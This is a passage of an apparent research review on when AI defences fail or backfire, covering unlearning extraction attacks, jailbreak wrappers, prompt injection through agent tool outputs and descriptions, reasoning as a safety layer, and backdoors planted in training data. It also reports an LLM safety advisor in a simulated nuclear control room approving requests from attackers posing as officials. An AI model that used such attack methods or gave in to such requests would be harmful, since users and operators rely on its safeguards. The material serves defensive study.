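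Later work found the same problem in language models, even with exact unlearning, where the developer retrains the model without the deleted data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume an attacker who kept the old version of a model and knows the first half of a deleted passage. For each next token, the attack combines the two models' probabilities:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new).

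When w is above 1, this exaggerates whatever the deletion changed, much as Zhou and colleagues exaggerated the difference between a safety-trained model and its base model. Suppose the old model gives the correct token a probability of 20% and a wrong one 30%, while the new model gives them 5% and 30%. The old model alone would choose the wrong token. With w = 2, the correct token's weight becomes 0.05 × 4², or 0.8, while the wrong token keeps a weight of 0.3.

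The table shows how often each method reproduced the rest of the passage exactly, on three standard benchmarks and two small models. In the break-even share, "capable attacker" means anyone who kept the old model.

| Benchmark and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% | 44% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 87% |
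| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 57% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 67% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% | 33% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 64% |

The baseline is the old model alone, which everyone would have had if the developer had deleted nothing. Attackers with both models extracted more than the old model alone allowed in every row, so the fallback assumption fails for those who kept the old one. Attackers without it can extract almost nothing, so deletion is still worthwhile for a hosted model whose old version few people recorded. But many people may have kept a copy of a popular open-weight model.

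The comparison may exaggerate the damage, because the reference attacker had only one model. An attacker who also had the original pre-trained model could try contrasting it with the old model instead. Wu and colleagues built their method on earlier work that did this with image generators. If that attack works as well on language models, the developer's deletion adds little to what attackers could already do.

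Many developers avoid the expense of retraining and instead teach the model to refuse questions about the deleted material. The refusals can reveal which questions are sensitive. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant that answers questions about most patients but refuses one that links a particular patient to HIV treatment, which suggests that the link exists.

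Their attack uses only the model's text output. It takes a list of names and typical wordings from questions that the model still answers, then searches for combinations that the model refuses. In tests with three models, three unlearning methods and three benchmarks, it always identified the subject when the model had forgotten only one person or pair. It also reconstructed 86–95% of the forgotten questions on average, although about a third or more of the questions it proposed were wrong. The list must include the right name, and in these tests it had between 24 and 223 entries.

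Standard tests of unlearning would not detect this, because they check whether the model still gives the forgotten answer. In one set of tests, Au and colleagues recovered 96% of the questions even though the models' answers shared no words with the deleted ones.

Whether these models are worse than the reference depends on what the attacker already knows. A model that had unlearned nothing would answer the question about the patient, which is worse for anyone the attacker already has in mind. But it would also answer questions about every other patient, so its answers wouldn't single this one out as having something to hide. Retraining without the data avoids teaching the model these revealing refusals, but anyone who kept the old model can then compare the two.

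## Wrappers and run-time steps that can raise attack success

Unlike a filter, a wrapper changes the prompt even when it misses an attack, so the model responds to a different prompt than the reference model would. Other run-time steps change what happens after the prompt arrives, for example by adding a second model's advice or making the model reason for longer. Any of these changes could make a harmful answer more likely, but few studies have shown convincingly that one did.

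### Answering an altered prompt

When a wrapper changes a prompt before the model answers it, the answer can be more harmful than the model's answer to the original prompt would have been. This can happen for some prompts even if the wrapper reduces harm on average.

If a wrapper only rewrites the user's text, the help it can give an attacker is limited, because its output, D(x), is itself a prompt that someone facing the unprotected model could have typed. An attacker who always found the best prompt would gain nothing from the wrapper. One with less time or skill might gain, because the wrapper could turn a failed attempt into a successful one. The limit doesn't apply to wrappers that also edit a hosted model's system prompt, which users cannot do themselves, or to wrappers that combine several answers.

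SmoothLLM, a well-known combining wrapper, copies the prompt several times, changes random characters in each copy, has the model answer every copy, and goes with the majority. Its developers designed it to stop attack strings produced by automated search, which look like gibberish and often stop working after a few changes. *Breaking the Assumptions* cites published results in which one such attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters. But a role-play story that persuades a model to break its rules keeps its meaning despite a few typos, so every copy still contains the attack.

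The vote then exaggerates whatever the model was inclined to do. Suppose there are ten copies, the model complies with each one with probability q, and the system complies only if at least six copies succeed. The chance of that is the sum of

C(10, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(10 − k)

for k from 6 to 10, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of ten. A prompt that works 30% of the time on the unprotected model then works about 5% of the time, but one that works 70% of the time now works about 85% of the time. The vote protects against weak attacks and helps strong ones.

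Having a model paraphrase the prompt removes gibberish, but the paraphrase has to keep the meaning for legitimate requests to work, so it also keeps any attack that lies in the meaning. Paraphrasing might even replace the wording that would have made the model refuse.

### The audit of six defences

*Breaking the Assumptions*, from August 2026, tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It tested five of the defences against 100 fluent jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources. It tested the sixth, a conversation monitor, only against multi-turn attacks. The paper does not report results for those attacks on undefended models, so the monitor results cannot test the fallback assumption. Another model judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its verdicts.

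Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The table gives the rates for these two models with each defence, and how many of the six models did worse than with no defence.

| Defence | What the model receives | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Models above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original prompt | 24% | 56% | – |
| SmoothLLM | Copies with random typos | 38% | 49% | 2 |
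| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Copies with masked words filled in | 36% | 28% | 1 |
| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrases and similar rewrites | 32% | 62.5% | 3 |
| Erase-and-Check | Original prompt, unless blocked | 20% | 43% | 3 |
| Perplexity filter | Original prompt, unless blocked | 11% | 52% | 2 |

In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The largest increase was 14 points, for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. The audit suggests that random typos leave the meaning of an attack intact but disrupt the surface features that trigger refusal, which could make a borderline model comply. If so, more typos should make the problem worse, but the audit did not test this. Voting alone could not produce the whole increase, because under the rule above it could raise an average success rate of 24% to at most about 30%.

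There are good reasons to doubt that the defences caused these increases. If SmoothLLM had no effect on Phi-4, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). With 30 comparisons, about one result that strong would be expected by chance, and the audit does not correct for this.

The perplexity filter is meant to flag prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, but it flagged none in 3,000 records. A second rule, based on token counts, held back 803 records, which may explain why Phi-4's attack success rate fell to 11%. Gemma 4's rate, however, was 5% in these runs and 0% in the baseline. Holding back prompts cannot make a model comply with more of them, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps through random sampling or a software setting.

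Erase-and-Check has the same problem. It deletes parts of the prompt, runs a filter on what is left, and then blocks or passes the original. Under this defence, DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11%, the largest increase among the models that had refused every prompt without a defence. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase (p ≈ 0.0007 on a standard test), but a component that only blocks should not have caused it either. The remaining explanation is a difference in how the audit ran the two conditions. The audit attributes all the increases in these models to the defences because the models had refused everything without them. But five of the 11 increases came from designs that can only block, and whatever caused those could have caused the other six.

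The paraphrasing results are also inconclusive. Phi-4 and Granite both did worse under Semantic Smoothing, by 8 and 6.5 points, but the same standard test gives p-values of about 0.15 and 0.28. Self-Denoised Smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens and asks the model to fill them in, had the strongest effect of any wrapper. It halved Granite's attack success rate (p < 0.001), although 43 of its 600 runs across the six models ended in errors. The audit shows that these wrappers give little reliable protection against fluent jailbreaks, but it does not establish that they make models easier to attack.

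### Image defences that weakened the classifier

The attackers in the audit reused public prompts and did not know which defence they faced. An attacker who knows how a wrapper will alter an input can prepare for it, and research on image classifiers shows how much this can help. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that adjust each image, or the classifier itself, while the system is running. The attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels, and each defence is scored by its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system still classifies correctly.

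Four of the nine defences lowered the robust accuracy of a classifier that was already robust, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. One made no difference. The other four improved classifiers that had almost no robustness to begin with, but the highest robust accuracy among them was only 33.7%. All nine also slowed the system, by a factor of 2 to 518.

The 5.5-point drop came from a defence called AID-purifier, which uses a second network to recognise attacked images and alters each image until it looks clean. Adding the purifier raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0% against attacks built for the classifier alone, but lowered it to 43.8% against attacks built for the combined system. A developer who tested only with attacks built for the classifier alone would have concluded that the purifier helped. The drop is larger than sampling error would normally produce with 1,000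 images, but the drops of 1 to 2 points in the other three cases are less certain.

A purifier changes an image after the attacker has finished with it. An attacker who can predict the change can choose a starting image that the purifier will push towards the wrong answer. The same strategy could work against language-model wrappers, and tests that use only fixed prompts may miss it.

### A layered defence that helped under adaptive attack

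The best counterexample so far comes from *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), which did use an adaptive attacker. The attacker was another language model that had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful goals and could revise its prompt after seeing each reply. It had the same limit against the undefended models, which a fair test of the fallback assumption requires.

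The first of the two simple wrappers tested, a self-reminder, adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests. The second, spotlighting, encloses the message in markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The layered defence combines both, then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh conversation and replace it with a refusal if the answer looks harmful.

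| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The adaptive attacker succeeded more often than the fixed prompts against every defence, but also against the undefended models. With the layered defence, attack success was still 29.3 points below the baseline on Qwen and 36.0 points below it on Llama. Even with the two simple wrappers, which have no output check, it remained well below the baseline on both models.

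The output check accounts for most of the layered defence's advantage over spotlighting. With fixed prompts on Qwen, the two input layers together would have let 18.3% of attacks through, compared with 20.3% for spotlighting alone, and the check cut that to 9.7%. The input layers caused most of the extra refusals. On a set of harmless requests written to look suspicious, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

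Bayoumi and colleagues also tested paraphrasing against the fixed prompts, where it lowered attack success from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama. The increases in the audit therefore do not seem to be a general effect of paraphrasing. Two other wrappers add a fake reply to make the user's task look finished. With these, attack success was 2.7 and 4.0 points above the baseline on Qwen, but 5.4 and 6.7 points below it on Llama. The researchers attribute the increases on Qwen to sampling.

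An early version of the layered defence applied its wrappers only to prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these reached the model unchanged and accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. This failure fits the fallback assumption, because getting past the classifier only gave the attacker the undefended model.

The attacker in these tests was a seven-billion-parameter model that had only ten attempts, so a stronger attacker might find weaknesses specific to a wrapper, as the attacks on AID-purifier did.

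### Defences that cover one channel

AI agents face an additional problem because harmful instructions can reach them by several routes. An agent reads both the output of its tools, such as web page text, and descriptions of what each tool does. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical malicious instructions in either the tool outputs or the tool descriptions. The more dangerous channel depended on the model. Gemini 3 Flash followed the instructions 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% of the time in tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed them 54.9% of the time in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions.

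They then tested three defences with three models on a set of banking tasks.

| Defence | Attacks through tool outputs | Attacks through tool descriptions | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request and spotlighting both lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs. For attacks through tool descriptions, the rates were 3.5 and 2.8 points higher, respectively, than with no defence. These increases are too small to need an explanation. Marking tool outputs as untrustworthy might lead a model to trust unmarked content more, but the study did not test that idea.

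Sakib and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for these figures. The percentages for tool descriptions are consistent with about 141 attempts per defence, which would make the increases five and four extra successes. Differences that small would arise by chance more than half the time. The benefits are uncertain too. Spotlighting's improvement on tool outputs appears to come from a single attempt, and even the drop from 18.1% to 10.4% is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

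An attacker who can choose the channel would attack through tool descriptions whether or not the agent had either of these defences, and would succeed about half the time either way. The defences are therefore easy to bypass, but there is no good evidence that they leave the agent worse off. Filtering the tools stopped both kinds of attack, but it did so by withholding tools from the agent, which then completed fewer than half as many legitimate tasks.

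### An advisor whose effect depended on the model

Some systems add an AI model that reviews what the others do and advises them. The others read its advice, so bad advice can cause harm that failing to block an attack would not. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested such an advisor in a simulated nuclear control room. Copies of one language model played all the operators, including the safety advisor, while an attacker sent them misleading messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost a critical safety function, such as the ability to cool the reactor.

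In one configuration, adding the advisor cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude advisor approved many requests from attackers posing as managers or officials, while the GPT advisor vetoed such requests, which may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that a safeguard made from a language model cannot be treated as a fixed rule, since its effect depends on which model is used.

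The full results are less clear-cut. The researchers ran the comparison under four conditions, with 72 sessions planned for each combination. The guardrails are ten optional checks on the operators' messages and actions.

| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini, no advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, advisor | Claude Haiku 4.5, no advisor | Claude Haiku 4.5, advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, no guardrails | 26.4% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
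| Normal operation, all guardrails | 20.8% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Accident, no guardrails | 23.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| Accident, all guardrails | 29.2% | 29.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

The advisor lowered the attack success rate for Claude in three of the four conditions. The largest increase in the table was for GPT, whose rate rose by nearly 17 points when the simulation began with an accident and no guardrails. On average across the four conditions, the advisor lowered the rate by about 3 points for both models.

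With 72 sessions on each side, chance could easily explain Claude's 10-point increase (p ≈ 0.2), but not GPT's fall to 1.4%. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so some of the differences may come from how effective those messages happened to be. Lee and colleagues warn that the sharpest contrast comes from one configuration and one random seed, and should be repeated. In the logs, the advisor does sometimes approve the attacker's requests, which is a believable way for a safeguard to backfire. It is still unknown whether this happens often enough to outweigh the attacks the advisor stops.

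### Reasoning as an optional layer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers add this mainly to improve performance on hard problems, but it also gives a model a chance to notice that a request is harmful. Reasoning can therefore act as a safety layer, but it is easy to remove. Anyone running an open-weight model can make it skip the reasoning, and some models have a setting for this. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attackers could sometimes trick a hosted model into skipping its reasoning.

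In early work, OpenAI found that giving its o1-preview and o1-mini models more time to reason lowered attack success in many tests, often to nearly zero. The extra time helped less with requests that are acceptable in some circumstances, because attackers could invent a context in which the rules allowed an answer.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, found that longer reasoning about manipulated images mainly helped models that already had some resistance to them. One of their experiments also suggests that a written safety instruction can make a model easier to attack. They told models to ignore any text in an image, then used an automated search to alter the image until the model gave a chosen reply. The search tracks a loss that falls as it gets closer to that reply. For a model with no special training, the instruction lowered the loss after 100 steps from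 6.4 to 2.9, but for the most resistant model it raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2. These are averages of only two runs, and in a different task a similar instruction made the first model slightly harder to attack.

Comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off have mixed results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight models on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. For 70–97% of the requests, reasoning did not change whether a model usually complied. On the rest, three models became more willing to answer both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B became less willing. The researchers could often predict the outcome from the model's internal activations before it had written any reasoning, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

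Several studies of the Qwen3 family found that reasoning made models less safe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion-parameter version. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that reasoning made four Qwen3 models less safe but better at mathematics. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that it made nearly all the open and closed models tested more vulnerable to jailbreaks. But *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and only the smallest and largest riskier, so the result seems to depend on the requests and the method of scoring.

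The measured effect of reasoning on safety depends heavily on whether the reasoning text is scored. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful material. Averaged over four models on one set of requests, the unsafe share was 9.3% without reasoning and 16.3% with it. Counting only final answers, the share with reasoning was 10.8%, so most of the apparent increase came from text that a developer could hide from users. The larger figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model, because the person running it can read the reasoning.

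Reasoning helped more against attackers who write the opening words of the model's reply, which requires open weights or a service that allows it. Under the strongest version of this attack on one set of requests, none of GPT-OSS-120B's responses were unsafe when it reasoned, and 35.2% were unsafe when it skipped reasoning. An attacker therefore gains by making this model skip its reasoning, but the comparison doesn't show whether that leaves it less safe than a model that never had the reasoning step.

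Developers can also insert safety reminders or moments of self-reflection into a model's reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested three such methods. Harmful compliance fell in 10 of 12 combinations of model and method, though usually the model also refused more harmless requests. Regular self-reflection left harmful compliance unchanged in Qwen3-8B and raised it from 26.5% to 29.8% in GPT-OSS-20B. The test used 2,500 harmful requests, so this increase is less likely to be noise than those in the smaller studies, though it is one result out of 12. GPT-OSS-20B also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, which suggests that self-reflection made it more willing to answer in general.

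Researchers would need two models with the same starting point and safety training to find out whether a model that skips its reasoning is less safe than one that never learned to reason. Li and colleagues include some pairs of reasoning and direct-answer models that share a base model, but they ran each one in its usual mode. Their results come closer to this comparison for distilled models, which are existing models that DeepSeek trained further on the written reasoning of its stronger R1 model. These were generally less safe than the models they started from, whether or not they used their reasoning. Under one attack, Llama 3.1 70B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after this training.

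Switching the reasoning off generally did not restore the original model's safety, so the fallback assumption fails in this comparison. The reasoning step is probably not the cause. DeepSeek's training aimed to make the models more capable, but it may also have weakened their refusals, and skipping the reasoning step at run time would not undo that.

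## When a defence changes what the model learns

Some defences, unlike a reasoning step, consist entirely of training, so an attacker has no component to disconnect and the developer has no unprotected model to return to. The earliest evidence on such defences comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Training a classifier against one kind of attack sometimes made it more vulnerable to another. This does not show whether the training also leaves a model worse off after an attacker beats the defence.

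### Training on altered images

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for pixel changes too slight for a person to notice, by attacking it throughout training. For each training image x with correct label y, a search looks for the small change d that most increases the loss, a measure of the model's error. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Its goal is to minimise the total, over all training images, of

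max loss(f(x + d), y), where no pixel changes by more than ε.

The budget ε is a fraction of the range from black to white. For small colour photographs, researchers often use 8/255, or about 3%.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on the same photographs. The ordinary one labelled 95% of new photographs correctly, but none after an attack within this budget. The adversarially trained one labelled 87% correctly without an attack and 47% after one.

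Every update to the weights depends on the altered images, so the reference model can't be recovered from the protected one. A developer has to train it separately on the same data without the alterations. This takes little compute for small image classifiers, and researchers have usually done it, so their comparisons have the baseline that most studies of refusal training lack.

### Ignoring changes that matter

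A model that learns to ignore small changes to an image may also ignore the few that change what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change. An overly robust classifier still labels the changed image a 3.

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its label when an image changes by up to a set amount. If that limit is larger than the smallest change that makes people see a different digit in a given image, the model learns to keep the old label for an image that people now read differently. If the limit is smaller, the model may still be fooled by larger changes that leave the digit the same to people. Pixel distance is a poor guide to which changes matter, because replacing the main object in a photograph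 can alter the pixels no more than adding noise that nobody notices. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always matched human judgment would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a measure could label an image by finding the nearest labelled example.

To test this, they altered 100 digits automatically under each of three limits and asked 40 people to label the results. They kept the images in which people saw a new digit, and ran them through one undefended classifier and five robust ones. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the people.

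| Type of change | Undefended classifier | Robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 27–58% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

Some of these changes were outside the limits that a particular classifier was built to withstand. But the classifier adversarially trained for changes of up to 0.3 got none of the images in the second row right. That row covers only the 21 images, out of 100, in which people agreed on a new digit. In a larger set of models, too, the larger the changes a model was trained to withstand, the less often it agreed with people. Even training for changes below 0.1 left a model worse than the undefended classifier. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

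Mathematical guarantees did not help either. One classifier came with a proof that it would still label at least 87% of test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier's labels matched people's on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it treated the original label as correct for every altered image.

The experiments tested all the classifiers on the same images, so the attack effort was equal. But an attacker with access to the undefended classifier could probably attack it more effectively. Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to invisible noise, so the attacker could turn the 3 into a 5 and then add noise that makes the classifier output "3". Robust training therefore makes things worse mainly when the attacker can't tailor noise to the model. The experiments also cover only handwritten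 digits, the only task for which anyone had built classifiers that tolerate large changes.

### Revealing who was in the training data

A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, since being in a hospital's training data implies having been a patient there.

Adversarial training keeps a model's answers steady when training images are slightly altered, but it works less well on new images. Song and colleagues tested a photograph classifier trained this way. Its accuracy under attack was 96% on training images and 47% on new ones. An attacker can use this gap by altering an image and checking whether the model stays confident in the correct label. If it does, the image was probably in the training data.

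Random guessing is right half the time when half the images come from the training data, so Song and colleagues report the attacker's advantage, 2 × (accuracy − 50%). For each set of images, the table compares an ordinary model with the most exposed robust model.

| Images | Advantage, ordinary model | Advantage, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 11.7% | 52.1% |
| Clothing | 14.2% | 29.0% |
| Photographs | 14.9% | 51.3% |

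For the photographs, the attacker guessed correctly 76% of the time instead of 57%. The attacker did not need the method designed for robust models, because checking the model's confidence in unaltered images already gave 75% accuracy. The leak also grew with the strength of the defence, with attack accuracy rising from 67% at a budget of 2/255 to 72% at 4/255 and 76% at 8/255.

The one exception was on the clothing images, where three defences with provable guarantees leaked less than the ordinary model. Attack accuracy was 51–53% for these defences, compared with 57% for the ordinary model. The defended models fitted their training data poorly, mislabelling 10–25% of it, and Song and colleagues suspected that they leaked less only for this reason. They applied one of the three methods to a fifth of the photographs, few enough for a model to fit closely, and attack accuracy was as high as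 78.5%, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary model.

### Making backdoors easier to plant

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, much as in the certifier experiments described earlier. They add a mark, such as a small patterned square, to some of the images, and the model learns to assign any image with that mark to a target category. Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training makes such backdoors easier to plant. They marked only images that already belonged to the target category and left every label correct, which makes the tampering harder to spot.

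| Images | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each model relies on. An ordinary classifier uses many faint patterns that a slight alteration can destroy. Adversarial training pushes the model towards features that survive such alterations, and a bold square that always appears with the same label is such a feature. The explanation may be incomplete, because a subtler mark that only removed the blue from a small area also worked better on robust models.

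According to the summary review that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, the finding would be clearer as a claim about features than as a general trade-off. Weng and colleagues' results support this narrower reading. When the attacker could also change the labels, the backdoor worked on ordinary models 100% of the time for small photographs and 98.1% of the time for larger ones. Adversarial training therefore gives little extra help to attackers who can change the labels, and mainly helps those who must leave them correct.

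The effect also depends on how images are altered during training. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoor success rose with the size of the alterations allowed in training up to 12/255, but fell to nearly zero at 16/255, where the model's ordinary accuracy was only about 70%. They also trained models on images whose pixels had been moved slightly instead of changed in brightness. This cut the success of a small patch from 100% to 3%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 95% to 84%. It did not work well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, whereas standard adversarial training cut that attack's success from 98% to 5%. Combining the two kinds of training lowered average success across seven attacks from 97% to 2% and reduced accuracy by 13 points.

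A developer can also repair a model after training. One method reconstructs the likely mark and teaches the model to ignore it. On the robust ImageNet model, this cut backdoor success from 65.4% to 1.1%, below the 3.9% for an ordinary model without the repair. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists four further papers on the trade-off. It also notes that backdoors can serve as watermarks, hidden behaviours that help developers prove a model is theirs. A model that learns backdoors easily might be an advantage for that purpose.

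### Overfitting and memorisation as a common cause

Duddu and colleagues propose that two properties of training explain many of these interactions. The first is overfitting, which they measure as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The second is memorisation of individual records. For one record, it equals

P(correct label when the record is in the training data) − P(correct label when it is not).

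Duddu and colleagues argue that an effective defence can increase, reduce or depend on overfitting and memorisation, and so change the model's exposure to attacks that exploit them. They list factors that influence both properties, including the size of the training set, the number of rare examples and the model's capacity. If a model labels an unusual photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 40% of the time otherwise, its memorisation of that photograph is 0.55, the difference between the two rates.

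The account fits the privacy results well. Song and colleagues found that removing individual photographs from the training data changed the robust model's predictions more than the ordinary model's, which is memorisation by the definition above. The account also explains the exception, since a model that barely fits its training data can leak little about it. But it would have been hard to predict the results from the account alone, because adversarial training has opposing effects and their net result has to be measured. It needs a model with high capacity and widens the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and new ones, both of which should increase the leak. It also moves most training records further from the boundary between categories and favours stable features, which should reduce the leak.

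The account fits backdoors less well. Higher capacity should help a model memorise a planted mark, as the account says. But Duddu and colleagues associate stable features with less memorisation, whereas Weng and colleagues found that a preference for stable features makes the mark easier to learn.

The account does not explain the misread digits. The overly robust classifiers did well on new digits from the usual collection, so the gap between training and test accuracy was not the problem. They failed on images of a 3 that someone had turned into a 5, because neither the training nor the test data contained such images and the training objective gave them the wrong label.

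### What further tests added

Explaining known interactions is easier than predicting new ones. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing defences against risks they were not designed for. In its first results, adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden characteristic such as a person's race. The attack's accuracy for race rose from 58.6% to 60.6% on census records, while on face photographs it rose at some training budgets and fell back at the largest.

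Adversarial training may make models easier to copy. A thief can send inputs to a model and train a copy on its answers. In the face photographs, agreement between the original and the copy rose from 88% to nearly 100% as the training budget increased. But the share of agreed answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%, because the original had become less accurate. Such a copy is useful for studying the original's weaknesses but less useful as a replacement.

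The library also revealed an interaction that reduces risk. Differentially private training limits how much any single record can affect the weights and adds random noise, so that outsiders can't tell whether the record was in the training data. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in the training data for a three-billion-parameter language model that classified short texts, then trained the model with differential privacy. The table shows how often the backdoor worked under the stricter of two privacy settings.

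| Poisoned records (of 67,349) | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

Private training limits each record's influence, but this does little when thousands of records push in the same direction. A developer who tested only 67 poisoned records would conclude that it stops backdoors, but would find it useless if they tested only 3,367. The stricter setting also reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 points. Private training can even make poisoning more effective, as it did in work on simpler models that Waheed and colleagues cite.

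### Side effects in language models

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison for chatbots, CrossRiskEval, which tests whether a defence against one risk changes others. The researchers applied six defences, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to each of three open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters, giving 18 defended models. They scored every model on nine measures, three for each kind of risk, and looked at the six that each defence was not designed to improve.

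Excluding 11 comparisons in which the risk was close to zero left 97. The other risk rose in 42 of these (43%), fell in 37 (38%), and did not clearly change in 18. Sixteen of the 18 defended models had at least one increase.

| Target of the defence | Other risks that rose | Other risks that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 17 |
| Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy | 11 | 12 |

Safety training was more likely to help with other risks than to worsen them. One method, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, reduced agreement with stereotypes by 20–61% in all three models. Fairness defences did worst, especially on privacy, where risk increased in 14 of 17 comparisons.

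The increases ranged from about 2% of the original risk to more than 200%. Relative figures can exaggerate a change from a low starting point, but some changes were also large in absolute terms. After one privacy defence, the smallest model failed to refuse 50% of harmful instructions, up from 37%. The same defence reduced such failures in the other two models, so the result is weak evidence about the method in general.

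Meng and colleagues ran each comparison five times, but the runs differed only in the random choices made while generating answers. Their statistical tests therefore show that two particular models behave differently, but training the models again might give a different pattern. Several measures are also indirect. The misuse score, for instance, counts every answer that isn't a refusal, whether or not it would help anyone do harm.

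Any extra training can change a model's behaviour, so the team picked four of the increases and gave the original models a similar amount of training on maths problems instead. The other risk fell in two cases and rose in the remaining two, but only by about a third as much as it had with the defence. Most of the effect in these four cases therefore seems to come from the defences themselves.

The team also examined 14 defended models that other researchers had released. Of 69 usable comparisons, 41 showed an increase in another risk and 8 showed a decrease. One model, trained to forget harmful knowledge, was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information. But attempts to extract real email addresses from it succeeded 60% more often than with the original model, which a check that used only direct requests would have missed.

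### A penalty on written reasoning

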